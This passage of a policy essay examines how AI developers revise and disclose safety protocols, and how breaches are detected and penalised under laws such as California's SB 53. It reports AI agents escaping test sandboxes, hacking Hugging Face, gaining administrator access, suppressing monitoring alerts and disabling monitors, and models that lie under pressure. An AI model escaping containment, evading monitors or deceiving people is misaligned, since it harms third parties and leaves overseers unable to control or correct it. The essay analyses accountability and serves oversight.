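Zhu designed the method, had a hypothesis about the result and settled every disputed case. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped with the first round of coding, and Claude models also carried out the reliability checks. No other person coded the changes independently. Anthropic is one of the companies under study, so the coding could be biased towards it, but its rates of 56% and 67% are close to the average and don't suggest favouritism.

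The models agreed well on which changes were material, but much less on whether a company had announced a change, partly announced it or left it out. When two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty cases, their agreement with the final codes on this second question was 0.59 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Most disagreements were about the boundary between announced and partly announced changes. The gap between weakenings and strengthenings depends on that boundary, which is the least reliable part of the coding.

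The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases and reclassified many changes from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. One can therefore be fairly confident that companies' accounts leave many material changes unclear, but much less confident about how many they omit entirely.

Readers can usually find silent changes, because most old versions remain available and anyone can compare two files with ordinary software. But Meta's current protocol is more than forty pages long, and even a specialist is unlikely to check every sentence of every new version.

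### Redlines, justifications and a duty to list changes

A redline is a copy of a document that marks every word its authors have deleted or inserted, but it doesn't explain why they made the changes. A justification gives their reasons, but a company could write a long and honest one for making its testing rules "less prescriptive" without revealing which rules it had removed.

Zhu compared the redline with Anthropic's changelog and version history for the move from version 3.0 to version 3.1, which materially changed five commitments. The redline marked all five changes. The changelog and version history alone omitted two of them on the strict reading and one on the lenient reading.

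Redlines also have weaknesses. This one contained fifteen blocks of edits, six of which were editorial, and readers had to work out which of the others mattered. For two of the five material changes, Anthropic didn't say anywhere whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. A redline of a complete rewrite would be even harder to use, because almost every line would be marked. Anthropic didn't publish a redline for version 3.0, the largest revision in the study.

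California's 30-day rule and the European Code both call for companies to explain their changes, but Zhu argues that a company can meet either duty with a general statement about a group of commitments.

In March 2026, Anthropic recorded in the changelog of its compliance framework that it had revised its risk tiers "across all four systemic risk categories to better align with our evolving threat models". Readers can't tell from this entry whether Anthropic made any tier easier or harder to reach. They couldn't check by comparing the texts either, because the three earlier versions were no longer on Anthropic's site when Zhu looked for them.

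Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker, in a form that readers can check against the text. Microsoft's entry might read: "We will discuss improvements to this framework at least every twelve months instead of every six (weaker)." This would take a company very little work, since its staff have just written the new version and already have the old one.

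Developers could still omit changes they considered immaterial from a list of changes, or place an important one among fifty trivial ones. A redline would help readers catch omissions, so the list and the redline work better together than alone. Zhu would accept a redline alone as satisfying the duty to disclose changes, but this seems too lenient because a redline doesn't label each change as strengthening or weakening the protocol. A useful rule would also require developers to keep old versions online.

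The study doesn't show whether SB 53 has made any difference. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% for the five after. But the two groups mostly involve different companies and different documents, and several of the documents are voluntary policies that the law's 30-day rule may not cover.

### The case for loose wording and frequent revision

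Vague wording is sometimes the honest choice, because developers are writing rules for abilities that don't exist yet and nobody knows which safeguards will work against them. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion and unfinished plans may be appropriate if a protocol's purpose is to help a company learn how to manage risk. They find current protocols better suited to that purpose than to holding companies to account.

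A precise number can also give false confidence. Google DeepMind's framework once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of when automated research becomes dangerous. It now refers only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". Removing the figure was reasonable if the company had found that it couldn't measure a doubling reliably. But the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, and few readers would have guessed from this that it had removed a number.

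Ranking companies by their silent revision rate would be a mistake, because it would penalise those that often revise their rules and try to explain what they changed. A company that never updates its protocol makes no silent changes, but its rules may be out of date. Cohere, which came last in SaferAI's scores, has published only one version and so has no silent revision rate. The ranking would also favour companies with vague protocols. A developer that promises to test its models "as appropriate" can halve its testing without revising its protocol.

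A company may have good reason to stay flexible about which tests it will run on next year's model. It has less reason to be vague about who decides whether to halt a release, or whether it will publish the reasons for that decision. Yet Stelling and colleagues found that most protocols use discretionary language for commitments to pause. They suggest that outside auditors could make up for some vague promises by checking what a company does in practice. That would help only if the auditors could see the company's internal records and report what they found.

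## Whether breaches are found and have consequences

A clear promise makes a developer accountable only if someone finds out when it is broken, someone with power over the developer responds, and the developer expects that response to hurt it more than the breach helps it. By late 2026 there had been enough disputes to test all three conditions. In most of these disputes the developer denies breaking any promise, and no court or regulator has decided who is right. They are therefore better evidence of what happens after an accusation than of how often companies break their rules.

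### GPT-5.3-Codex and an "ambiguous" rule

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities. The Midas Project, the watchdog that graded the Seoul signatories, accused OpenAI of breaking the law because it appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

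The evidence came from OpenAI's own publications. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the Midas Project's side of the dispute. OpenAI wrote at the start of its safety report on the model that it was activating the safeguards for a High rating, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said it had meant the safeguards to apply only if a model was also capable of long-range autonomy, meaning long stretches of work without human direction, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was unambiguous.

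OpenAI may well have intended the narrower rule. However, it also says it has no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy, so on its reading the safeguards depend on an ability it can't reliably test for. A cautious developer would apply the safeguards until it could rule the ability out. OpenAI took that approach to the model's cyber abilities, which it rated High as a precaution.

The legal position was simpler before May, when OpenAI published its separate compliance document. In February, the Preparedness Framework was the obvious candidate for the framework that SB 53 requires a company to follow. The attorney general could have asked a court to interpret the disputed passage, but there is no public sign that he did.

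### Missing risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

In the compliance document, OpenAI promises to assign each new model a risk tier in each of four categories, including loss of control. Each tier has its own mitigations. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project found none in the system cards and accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times.

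OpenAI answered that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and published the results. This is a reasonable reply for cyberattacks, since a reader who knows that OpenAI rated Astra Critical can guess that it belongs in a high tier. But the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control. OpenAI published relevant tests of Astra, such as whether it would attack the security systems around a task, but didn't use the results to assign a tier. Without a tier, outsiders can't tell which mitigations the company must apply.

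OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. The dispute would then be about whether SB 53 required it to include them in its public summary of the risk assessments. If it never assigned them, it failed to follow its own framework. Outsiders can't tell which happened, because the tiers are simply missing from the system cards, but the attorney general could find out by asking for the internal assessments. The accusation is weakest for harmful manipulation, which the European Code covers but California's definition of catastrophic risk largely doesn't.

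This is the easiest of the Midas Project's complaints to check, because it depends on whether a rating is there, but it may also be one of the less serious. OpenAI had tested Astra extensively and restricted access to it, so publishing the tiers might not have changed how it handled the model. The complaint matters more if OpenAI would have had to add protections against loss of control, the danger its agents had demonstrated in July.

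### Google's Deep Think and xAI's honesty threshold

Google and xAI have faced similar accusations. Google promised in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, it released an updated Deep Think, Gemini 3's mode for hard reasoning problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

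The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run more evaluations, which confirmed the release was safe. A week after the release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which would mean people had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

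That inference is plausible but unproven, because more time to reason can raise a model's score considerably. But the promise doesn't depend on which model produced the increase, and a rise from 31.1% to 84.6% is hard to describe as immaterial. Google's later reply is a better defence, because in the wording Gallagher quotes, Google promises evaluations but doesn't mention publishing them. Google kept its promise if the additional tests were good enough, but outsiders have only the spokesperson's word that they were.

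xAI had made the most precise promise in any of these disputes. In August 2025, it adopted the rule that it would not deploy a model that lied at least half the time on MASK, the benchmark for lying under pressure. One week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which according to Gallagher scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with such a model, because people use it as an agent that acts by itself.

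xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but the comparison makes sense only if it is the rate of dishonesty.) California couldn't have penalised the release of Grok Code Fast 1, because SB 53 wasn't yet in force. Since xAI removed the number in June 2026, critics have been unable to make the same accusation about a new model.

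These companies defended themselves by disputing the scope or meaning of a rule, and none publicly accepted that it had broken one. OpenAI said it had tried to clarify its intent, and xAI eventually deleted the threshold. Nobody outside xAI can tell whether the criticism led to the deletion, but a company found to have broken a rule can often change the text more easily than its conduct.

Detection also depends heavily on one small non-profit, the Midas Project, which brought all these complaints. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project and Encode, another group that supported SB 53, for documents including private communications about the bill and information about their funders. The groups called this intimidation. OpenAI said the subpoenas were part of its existing legal dispute with Elon Musk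 and were meant to preserve evidence. Whatever the motive, a small organisation needs lawyers to answer a subpoena, and the expense may make it hesitate before publishing another complaint.

Watchdogs can also detect only breaches that leave a contradiction in public documents. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. But if a company did give in and rated a dangerous model as safe, readers would see no contradiction between its protocol and its system card.

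### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left the isolated environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI was responsible.

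OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only days later, when Hugging Face, the victim, told it about the attack. Readers of OpenAI's safety documents could not have discovered the problem, because the agents ran on experimental models under internal testing and developers normally publish a system card only at release. SB 53's duty to report incidents probably didn't help either.

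OpenAI released its own technical account of the attack on 26 August, called the attack a "warning shot", and promised more isolated test environments, restricted internet access and increased monitoring. METR investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings the same day. These documents helped outsiders understand the failure, but they were published only after Hugging Face had found it.

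### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His announcement of the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

California Attorney General Bonta cites two laws in the caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, which is something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. He doesn't mention SB 53 in the caption or the opening paragraphs. SB 53 could still support the case, because a breach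 of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But the state is asking for the penalties in the Unfair Competition Law, which are much smaller per violation than SB 53's.

Bonta had good reasons to choose the older laws. To use SB 53's ban on false statements, he would have to connect OpenAI's statements to catastrophic risk, and the Hugging Face attack fell far below California's threshold for a catastrophe. The older laws also let a court order a company to change what it does, while SB 53's enforcement clause provides for a fine.

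The state's deception claim concerns what OpenAI told the public about its internal testing. In the complaint, Bonta identifies three assurances as misleading:

- that OpenAI monitored its models robustly;
- that it tested them in sandboxes secure enough to prevent them from breaking out and causing damage;
- that it ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight.

He describes these assurances by subject in the opening paragraphs, without naming the documents they came from. He also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". This is the allegation closest to a breach of SB 53, but "internal policies" could mean the published protocols, unpublished rules, or both.

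Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. He also alleges that the company deliberately removes safeguards from models it is experimenting with, and that agents later gained administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's own critical systems. According to International Business Times UK, California also cites an incident on 20 September, when an agent escaped during a training run. OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes, but the run allegedly continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

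The state's best-known figure comes from Bonta, who says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That doesn't mean the agents successfully attacked 80 organisations.

OpenAI doesn't dispute that its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the state seemed to be targeting only OpenAI for a problem that all the leading laboratories have found. He also said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem and would continue to work with the attorney general. If other laboratories have the same problem, that is a reason to investigate them too, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI made misleading statements to its customers.

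The wording of OpenAI's assurances could decide the deception claim. The company could defend "robust" monitoring as an honest opinion, and argue that even a good sandbox sometimes fails. "Constant oversight" would be harder to defend if the state proves that the attack went on for more than two days and that OpenAI found out from the victim. OpenAI could answer the nuisance claim by arguing that an attack on one company isn't an injury to a considerable number of people. The state would then have to rely on the other incidents and the danger of future ones.

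No court had ruled on any of these points when International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reported the filing, and no later ruling is publicly known. There is also no public record of a penalty against any developer under SB 53. The lack of a penalty doesn't show that the companies complied, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and the attorney general could be investigating the Midas Project's complaints in private.

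### When publication reveals a breach

For GPT-5.3-Codex, the missing risk tiers and xAI's honesty threshold, anyone could compare the published protocol with the published report on the model and see a discrepancy. For Deep Think, the published material included the rule and a test score that raised suspicion, but no evidence about what Google had tested in private.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's public assurances served only as a standard for judging its conduct. Because of them, California could argue that the company had deceived people as well as endangered them. The nuisance claim concerns what OpenAI did, so Bonta could have brought it even against a company that had published nothing about safety.

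OpenAI's later disclosures did give the state more evidence. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that Bonta draws on OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also uses research OpenAI published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

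A developer's lawyers could conclude from this that publishing less about failures is safer. That would be bad for everyone else, since other developers need to know that agents can disable their monitors. But publishing less is also legally risky. Bonta accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, pointing out that it had publicly reported only 27 losses of control by the time he sued, compared with the 80 or more it had admitted to investigators. A court could reduce the incentive to hide problems by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for a lower penalty.

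### Reviewers whom the company invites

An outside reviewer can see things that a reader of public documents can't. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. In its review of the first report, a 2025 pilot, METR agreed that the risk was very low but questioned parts of the reasoning. Someone with only the public report would have had no independent opinion on whether the evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion.

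Anthropic chooses its own reviewers. When it introduced the current form of its policy in February 2026, it said that they should be free of major conflicts of interest, see the Risk Report with few or no redactions, and assess it publicly. These are good terms, particularly the right to publish. But the reviewers start from a report that the company wrote, so even a full copy wouldn't reveal a failure that Anthropic's staff didn't know about or left out.

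Evaluators who work inside a company could avoid this problem. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies embed outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to doing so, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's test logs in early July might have spotted the signs of escape that the company allegedly missed.

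Both pledges are voluntary, so the value of the scheme depends on the terms each company agrees to. An evaluator whom the company can dismiss at will may hesitate to report bad news. One who needs the company's permission to publish might know about 80 losses of control while the public hears about 27. The evaluator should therefore have a fixed term and a right to publish at least the number and severity of incidents, even when the details are withheld because they would help an attacker. The evaluator should also have access to incident records, because one who could test only finished models would have missed the Hugging Face attack, as readers of system cards did.

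Gallagher argues that outside checks also need rules that the company didn't write. In American financial auditing, a non-profit board supervised by a federal regulator sets the accounting standards, and auditors judge companies against them. AI has no equivalent board. She expects an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complies with its legal framework, because she thinks Anthropic designed the document to be easy to pass. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, by contrast defends SB 53's flexibility, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Under Ball's approach, an auditor could still usefully establish the facts but couldn't conclude that the standard was too low.

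### Employees and the limits of whistleblower protection

Employees learn about problems through their work, so nobody has to appoint them as checkers or grant them access. The engineers who run an evaluation may know that agents are escaping long before a reviewer arrives. But SB 53's whistleblower protection depends on a person's job, and an engineer who sets up test environments may be unsure whether it applies to them.

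The act also gives employees no general right to publish what they know. Someone who posted an escaped agent's logs online could face claims of breaking a confidentiality agreement or disclosing trade secrets, even if posting them was the quickest way to warn other companies.

Bonta plainly hopes for inside information. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office has invited anyone with relevant information to come forward. The complaint already quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees about a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control. The warning supports the claim that people close to the company saw the danger, but it is a general opinion, and the state will need witnesses who can describe particular tests.

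The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that the state tried a more direct method, demanding the names of all employees who had raised safety concerns. Investigators could then interview the people most likely to know what went wrong. But employees who raised concerns internally and in confidence may not want a state official to have their names, and colleagues with new concerns may keep quiet if they think they will be named too. It would be better to ask first what each concern was, and to ask for names only where investigators need a witness.

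### What regulators can demand

Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August, after Alabama had joined other states in a letter demanding transparency (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). He issued it under the section of the state's deceptive trade practices law that allows him to investigate, so he didn't need a law on frontier AI. The subpoena defines "OpenAI" to include its affiliates, officers, agents and board members, which makes it harder for one part of the company to say that another part holds the documents.

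In the subpoena, the state's lawyers defined the incident partly by reference to OpenAI's blog post as it stood on 6 August and Hugging Face's technical report as it stood on 19 August, so that later edits to either page would not change the definition. Readers of safety protocols could take the same precaution by citing dated versions.

California has served OpenAI with subpoenas as well. The Los Angeles Times dates the state's investigation and first reported subpoena to September, while International Business Times UK mentions one in October. Bonta says OpenAI responded with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and has refused to provide detailed information about every incident it knows of. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. The public can't tell which account is right without seeing the requests and the answers.

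Even so, OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control during the investigation, which it had not done in its publications. A regulator can ask questions that a company would rather not answer, and can seek a court order if the company refuses. The office also needs staff who know what to ask. In late 2025, Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" for this work, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

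| Checker | Who chooses it | What it can see | What it can make public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watchdog such as the Midas Project | Itself | Public documents and the company's answers to questions | Anything it finds |
| Outside reviewer of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Anthropic | The report, with few or no redactions | Its own assessment |
| Embedded evaluator | The company, under a voluntary pledge | Potentially tests and training in progress | Depends on the agreement |
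| Employee | Nobody | Whatever the job involves | SB 53 protects some reports to managers and authorities, but gives no general right to publish |
| State attorney general | Voters in California and Alabama | Documents and answers obtained by subpoena, subject to legal challenge | Evidence set out in a complaint, unless a court seals it |

People who check developers' compliance with their safety protocols tend to have less access if they are free to publish what they find. Attorneys general come closest to having both access and the freedom to publish, but they usually start investigating after something has gone wrong.

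### What a breach costs

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In spring 2026, Gallagher reported that Anthropic's annual revenue rate was approaching $20 billion. Reuters, citing one source, reported that the rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Neither figure is audited, and both are annual projections from recent revenue. A company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes at the lower rate and every 8 minutes at the higher one.

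The expected penalty is smaller still, because the state has to discover the breach and win its case. There is no good estimate of either chance. A rough substitute for the chance of discovery is the share of OpenAI's losses of control that it had publicly reported by the time California sued, which was 27 of 80 or more, or at most 34%. Losing control of an agent isn't necessarily a breach of SB 53, but the figure gives some idea of how often problems in testing become public. If California then obtained the maximum penalty in one case out of four, which is a generous assumption because it isn't known to have obtained any, the expected penalty would be 0.34 × 0.25 × $1 million, or $85,000.

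It would take about 350 such violations for the expected penalties to cancel out a $30 million gain from launching a model early. Better detection would help only a little. Anyone who looked could see that the risk tiers were missing, so the chance of discovery was close to 100%. On the same assumption about enforcement, the expected penalty would still be only $250,000 per violation.

A larger penalty would make much more difference. The European Union's maximum fine for a company with revenue of $20 billion is $600 million. With the same chances of discovery and punishment, the expected fine is $51 million, which is more than the expected gain from launching early. The Commission might impose far less than the maximum, but the European penalty could plausibly deter a large developer, which California's can't do by itself.

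The fines in California's suit against OpenAI are even smaller per violation. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves, or $5,000 from the two named OpenAI organisations together. How the court counts violations could matter more than the amount for each one. If it counted one violation for each of the 80 reported losses of control, the total would be $400,000. If it counted one for each customer who had received a misleading assurance, and there were 100,000 of them, the total would be $500 million.

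The state is also asking the court to make OpenAI give up any profits it gained through the alleged misconduct. That could be expensive, though the profit from carelessly testing an unreleased model would be hard to calculate. An injunction might cost more. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to implement monitoring systems and secure testing environments. OpenAI has already promised similar improvements and can revise those promises itself, but it would need the court's permission to depart from an order. Delaying a major training run by several weeks to comply could easily cost more than SB 53's maximum fine.

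Private organisations can add to the legal costs. A public-interest legal group sued OpenAI on 29 September over the Hugging Face attack, seven weeks before the state did, according to *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026). In November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX and demanded a halt to AI development, according to the Russian trade publication Sostav, citing MediaPost. Even if the companies win, they will have to pay lawyers and may have to hand over internal documents. If a company worries about what those documents contain, the prospect of handing them over could deter it more than the fine.

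Damage to a company's reputation is harder to measure. OpenAI announced stronger safeguards in August, before the non-profits or California sued, so the prospect of a judgment can't fully explain the decision. It may have feared losing customers, stricter laws or another, more damaging attack. Its managers may also have been alarmed by what their agents had done.

These more serious consequences followed an incident with an identifiable victim. Nobody is known to have sued over the missing risk tiers or the disputed safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, and nobody has shown that either harmed anyone. A developer can therefore expect serious trouble if its agents attack another company, but very little if it skips a precaution and no incident follows. Safety protocols consist mostly of precautions, and skipping one usually doesn't lead to an incident.

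## Whether publication helps or harms competitiveness

Developers probably worry more about their rivals than about prosecutors. California's legislators claimed that transparency can advance competition as well as accountability, while the Trump administration regards many state AI laws as a handicap for American companies. Both could be right, because "competitiveness" can refer to how one company fares against its rivals, how recklessly developers race each other, or how one country's AI industry fares against another's. A rule that slowed every American developer by a month would not change their positions relative to each other and might make them race less recklessly, but it would give Chinese developers a month to catch up.

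Publishing safety protocols could improve competition and still hurt a particular company. Bommasani and colleagues, whose report the legislators were echoing, expect transparency to help consumers make better-informed decisions. If buyers can compare developers' safety records, the market works better, but the company with the worst record loses customers.

### What publishing costs a company

Much of the cost that people blame on safety laws comes from the safeguards themselves. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, which would be $200 million on $1 billion worth of computing. In November, OpenAI said that its new safety requirements slow its releases. It would face the added expense and the delays even if it kept the safeguards secret.

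Publication adds to the competitive disadvantages of safeguards mainly by making them harder to drop. Once a large developer has described its monitoring in the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow, it can't quietly switch the monitoring off to save computing power. It has to change the framework and publish its reasons. This makes the company only slightly less flexible, since it can still make the change.

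The direct cost is paying staff and lawyers to write the protocol, review it every year, prepare a report on each new model and decide what to redact. There is no widely accepted estimate of this cost for SB 53, the RAISE Act or the European Code. CSIS compares the burdens of these rules but doesn't estimate what they cost. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, conclude that SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable incident makes compliance cheaper than it would have been under earlier drafts, but gives the government less information. They don't give a figure either.

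As a rough guess, a developer might employ 40 people full-time on the documents these laws require, at $500,000 each per year. That $20 million would be 4% of revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold, but 0.1% for a company with revenue of $20 billion. The smaller company would probably release fewer models and need fewer people, but the cost would still be a larger share of its revenue.

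Europe's rules also cover models trained with less computation. According to CSIS, outside estimates from May 2026 indicate that only three models were trained with more than 10^26 operations, California's threshold, and about fifteen with between 10^25, Europe's threshold, and 10^26. A company that had trained one of those fifteen could sell it in California without publishing a protocol, but in Europe it would have to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks.

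### Trade secrets and borrowed ideas

A frontier developer's most valuable secrets are how it trains its models and what data it uses. The ten subjects that SB 53 requires a protocol to cover include neither. A protocol is more likely to reveal how the company tests for dangerous abilities or protects its weights, and the law lets the company redact text to protect trade secrets and security.

Training schedules are harder to keep secret. SB 53 doesn't require developers to reveal them, but a company that wants credit for a delay has to disclose it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, notes that Anthropic revealed a training delay of more than a month in the registration statement for its share sale, filed on 26 October. The shares began trading on 19 November. Eleven days later, Dario Amodei announced the delay more widely, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic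 CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He said Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. Rivals now have a better idea of when Anthropic's next model might arrive and can plan their own launches accordingly.

Rivals can also copy published safety methods. In a footnote to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy. It also credits Meta's framework with informing the five criteria it uses to decide which dangers to track. OpenAI could borrow both ideas because its rivals had published them.

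Publishing their safety protocols hurt Anthropic and Meta only if the ideas in them gave the companies a commercial advantage, which seems unlikely. They may even have benefited if those ideas helped other developers prevent accidents, because an accident at one developer can lead to lawsuits and stricter laws for all of them. This reasoning doesn't apply to training methods, so a company can sensibly publish its safety procedures while keeping secret how it improves its models.

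### Customers, recruits and investors

Anthropic tries to show that responsible practices are possible and to use market forces to make other companies adopt them, a strategy it calls a "race to the top". Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei on how this works in hiring. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers sometimes have a similar effect.

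If this is right, publication helps a careful company recruit, because candidates can't choose an employer for a practice they have never heard of. But the evidence is an anecdote from the head of Anthropic, the company that benefits. Mowshowitz also points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to mention the practice whether or not it influenced them.

Publishing a protocol could also help a developer sell to banks, hospitals and governments, which often ask suppliers detailed questions about security. A salesperson could send the published document instead of writing new answers for each customer. This benefit is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how many contracts it wins. It should shrink once the law requires every large developer to publish. A company would then stand out only if buyers could tell that its protocol was better, and most protocols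 are too vague for buyers to compare easily.

Anthropic's registration statement, quoted by Tech Trenches, warns that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. However, the company's shares rose by about 7% on the morning the six-week delay made headlines. The blog concludes that investors didn't see the delay as a cost.

One morning's share price is not enough to show what investors thought of the delay. The delay had been in a public filing for five weeks, so the original share price may already have reflected it. MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was also adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, and funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares regardless of the delay.

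Publishing probably has a small direct cost for a leading developer and brings only small gains in trust. The largest uncertainty is legal exposure, since California is now using OpenAI's public assurances against the company in court. A developer can limit that risk by making sure its published claims are true, which also costs money but has other benefits.

### Why Anthropic and OpenAI supported some of these laws

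Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a few days before the legislature passed it. It argued that without such a law, developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. OpenAI was less supportive of the bill. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, both companies welcomed it but repeated that they would prefer a federal law.

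Anthropic had already offered legislators a template, its Frontier Model Transparency Framework. CSIS describes the framework as a proposal for rules on disclosing safety practices that would apply only to the largest systems and developers. A company that already publishes a protocol has an interest in such a law because its rivals would have to do the same work and could no longer save money by not publishing.

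OpenAI has similarly argued that common standards would keep careful companies from being put at a disadvantage. In its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman credit commercial competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, but they also propose a starting point for shared safety standards. The company had already advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS.

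Critics see a more self-interested motive. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's November essay, quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil. He objects that if a law covers only laboratories rich enough to hire large legal teams, those companies will shape it and shut newcomers out. He was criticizing Amodei's proposal for a legal speed limit on AI that helps build its successors, but the same objection could apply to a law requiring developers to publish their safety protocols.

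SB 53's revenue threshold largely addresses the concern that publication requirements burden start-ups. A start-up with revenue of $50 million owes only the basic transparency report on a frontier model, and by the time its revenue reaches $500 million, it can afford lawyers to handle the additional requirements. However, the threshold counts affiliates' revenue, so a start-up controlled by a large company could lose the exemption early.

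Le Pogam's objection would be stronger against a bill in Michigan. CSIS reports that the bill would cover developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on developing models over the previous year. A young company could exceed both amounts before earning anything. Large customers might also start to demand a protocol from every supplier, and a start-up would then need one to sell to them even if the law exempted it.

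The amendments suggest that incumbents have used their influence mainly to keep their own compliance costs low. According to CSIS, the more modest bills that mirror existing industry practice became law, while mandatory outside evaluation disappeared from the California and New York bills amid industry opposition. Anthropic's template omitted the security measures that appear in every other framework CSIS compared. Companies that mainly wanted to exclude small rivals would have had reason to support expensive audits for everyone.

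### An illustrative race between two developers

A simple example with made-up numbers shows when publication could slow a race. Two developers each choose whether to be careful or to go fast, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one developer's payoff, which includes its profits and its share of the harm if something goes wrong.

| | Rival is careful | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
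| Developer is careful | 4 | 0 |
| Developer goes fast | 3 | 2 |

Both developers do best if both are careful, but a careful developer with a fast rival gets nothing. Each developer's better choice therefore depends on the probability p that the other will be careful. Being careful yields 4p on average, while going fast yields 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Being careful is at least as good when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3.

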